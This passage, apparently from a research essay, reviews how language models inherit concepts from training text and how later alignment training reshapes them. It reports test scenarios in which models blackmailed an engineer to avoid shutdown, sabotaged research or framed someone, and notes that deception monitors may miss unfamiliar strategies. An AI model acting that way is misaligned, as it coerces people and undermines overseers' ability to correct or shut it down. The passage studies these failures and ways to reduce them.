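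Researchers may also find only the categories they look for. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, contrasts starting from a network's own neurons and circuits with starting from a list of hypothesised features and trying to extract them. Cammarata favours the first approach and argues that most neurons are understandable. That would reduce the problem, but researchers would still have to describe each neuron in human terms. Unlabelled clusters of moral sentences barely matched the moral foundations, which showed that a model's main divisions can differ from the ones on a researcher's list.

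This could weaken safety monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team says it is giving more attention to methods that inspect activations, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A monitor trained on human examples of deception may work well on familiar kinds of lies but could miss a harmful strategy that people have not named. Its good score on the familiar examples would not reveal this weakness.

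### What later training changes

Developers can change some of what a model learns from its original training text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines one inherited category, the AI character. In fictional test scenarios, models including Anthropic's Claude 4 family had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether later training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, but concluded that this training had mostly failed to cover such situations. It consisted largely of ordinary conversations, so when a model had to act on its own using software tools, it fell back on expectations from its original training text. The researchers think many of those expectations came from science fiction.

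Two results support the idea that language models learn misconduct from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misconduct, even though the stories were not about blackmail. This second result shows that stories can change the behaviour, but not that earlier stories caused it. Testing that would require training a model without the science fiction.

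The researchers also compared several kinds of training on example conversations. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens (millions) | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| An AI resists temptation in similar scenarios | 30 | 15 |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 | about 3 |
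| The same, with more examples | 85 | about 1 |
| An AI advises users on ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The advice data worked as well as a set 28 times its size, although the dilemmas in it were faced by the user rather than the AI. It also led to better results on a broader assessment of behaviour. Its quality came largely from a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of training on such documents persisted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

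Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that what a model learns from examples depends on its earlier training text. They trained models on documents discussing different specifications of the desired behaviour, then gave them all the same alignment training. The resulting models could have different values. Examples of good behaviour are compatible with many principles, and the earlier text seems to influence which one the model generalises from.

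These findings do not show that developers can reliably replace inherited categories. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had likewise found that training on close copies of a test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Their successes came from particular kinds of data, and they do not fully understand why those kinds work.

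Models may also keep their inherited expectations after training changes their behaviour. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with much better alignment scores. This suggests that training can teach a model how a particular character judges things without changing everything else it learned about how AIs or people judge them.

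Both studies measured behaviour, so they cannot show whether the underlying categories changed. Researchers could compare the model's internal directions for fairness, authority and harm before and after training on a constitution, both when the model answers as Claude and when it plays someone else. If the directions changed only when it answered as Claude, the training would have added a viewpoint to the inherited ones. If they changed for every character, the training would have altered the categories themselves. Even then, the new categories would come from human text, since people wrote the constitution in ordinary moral language.
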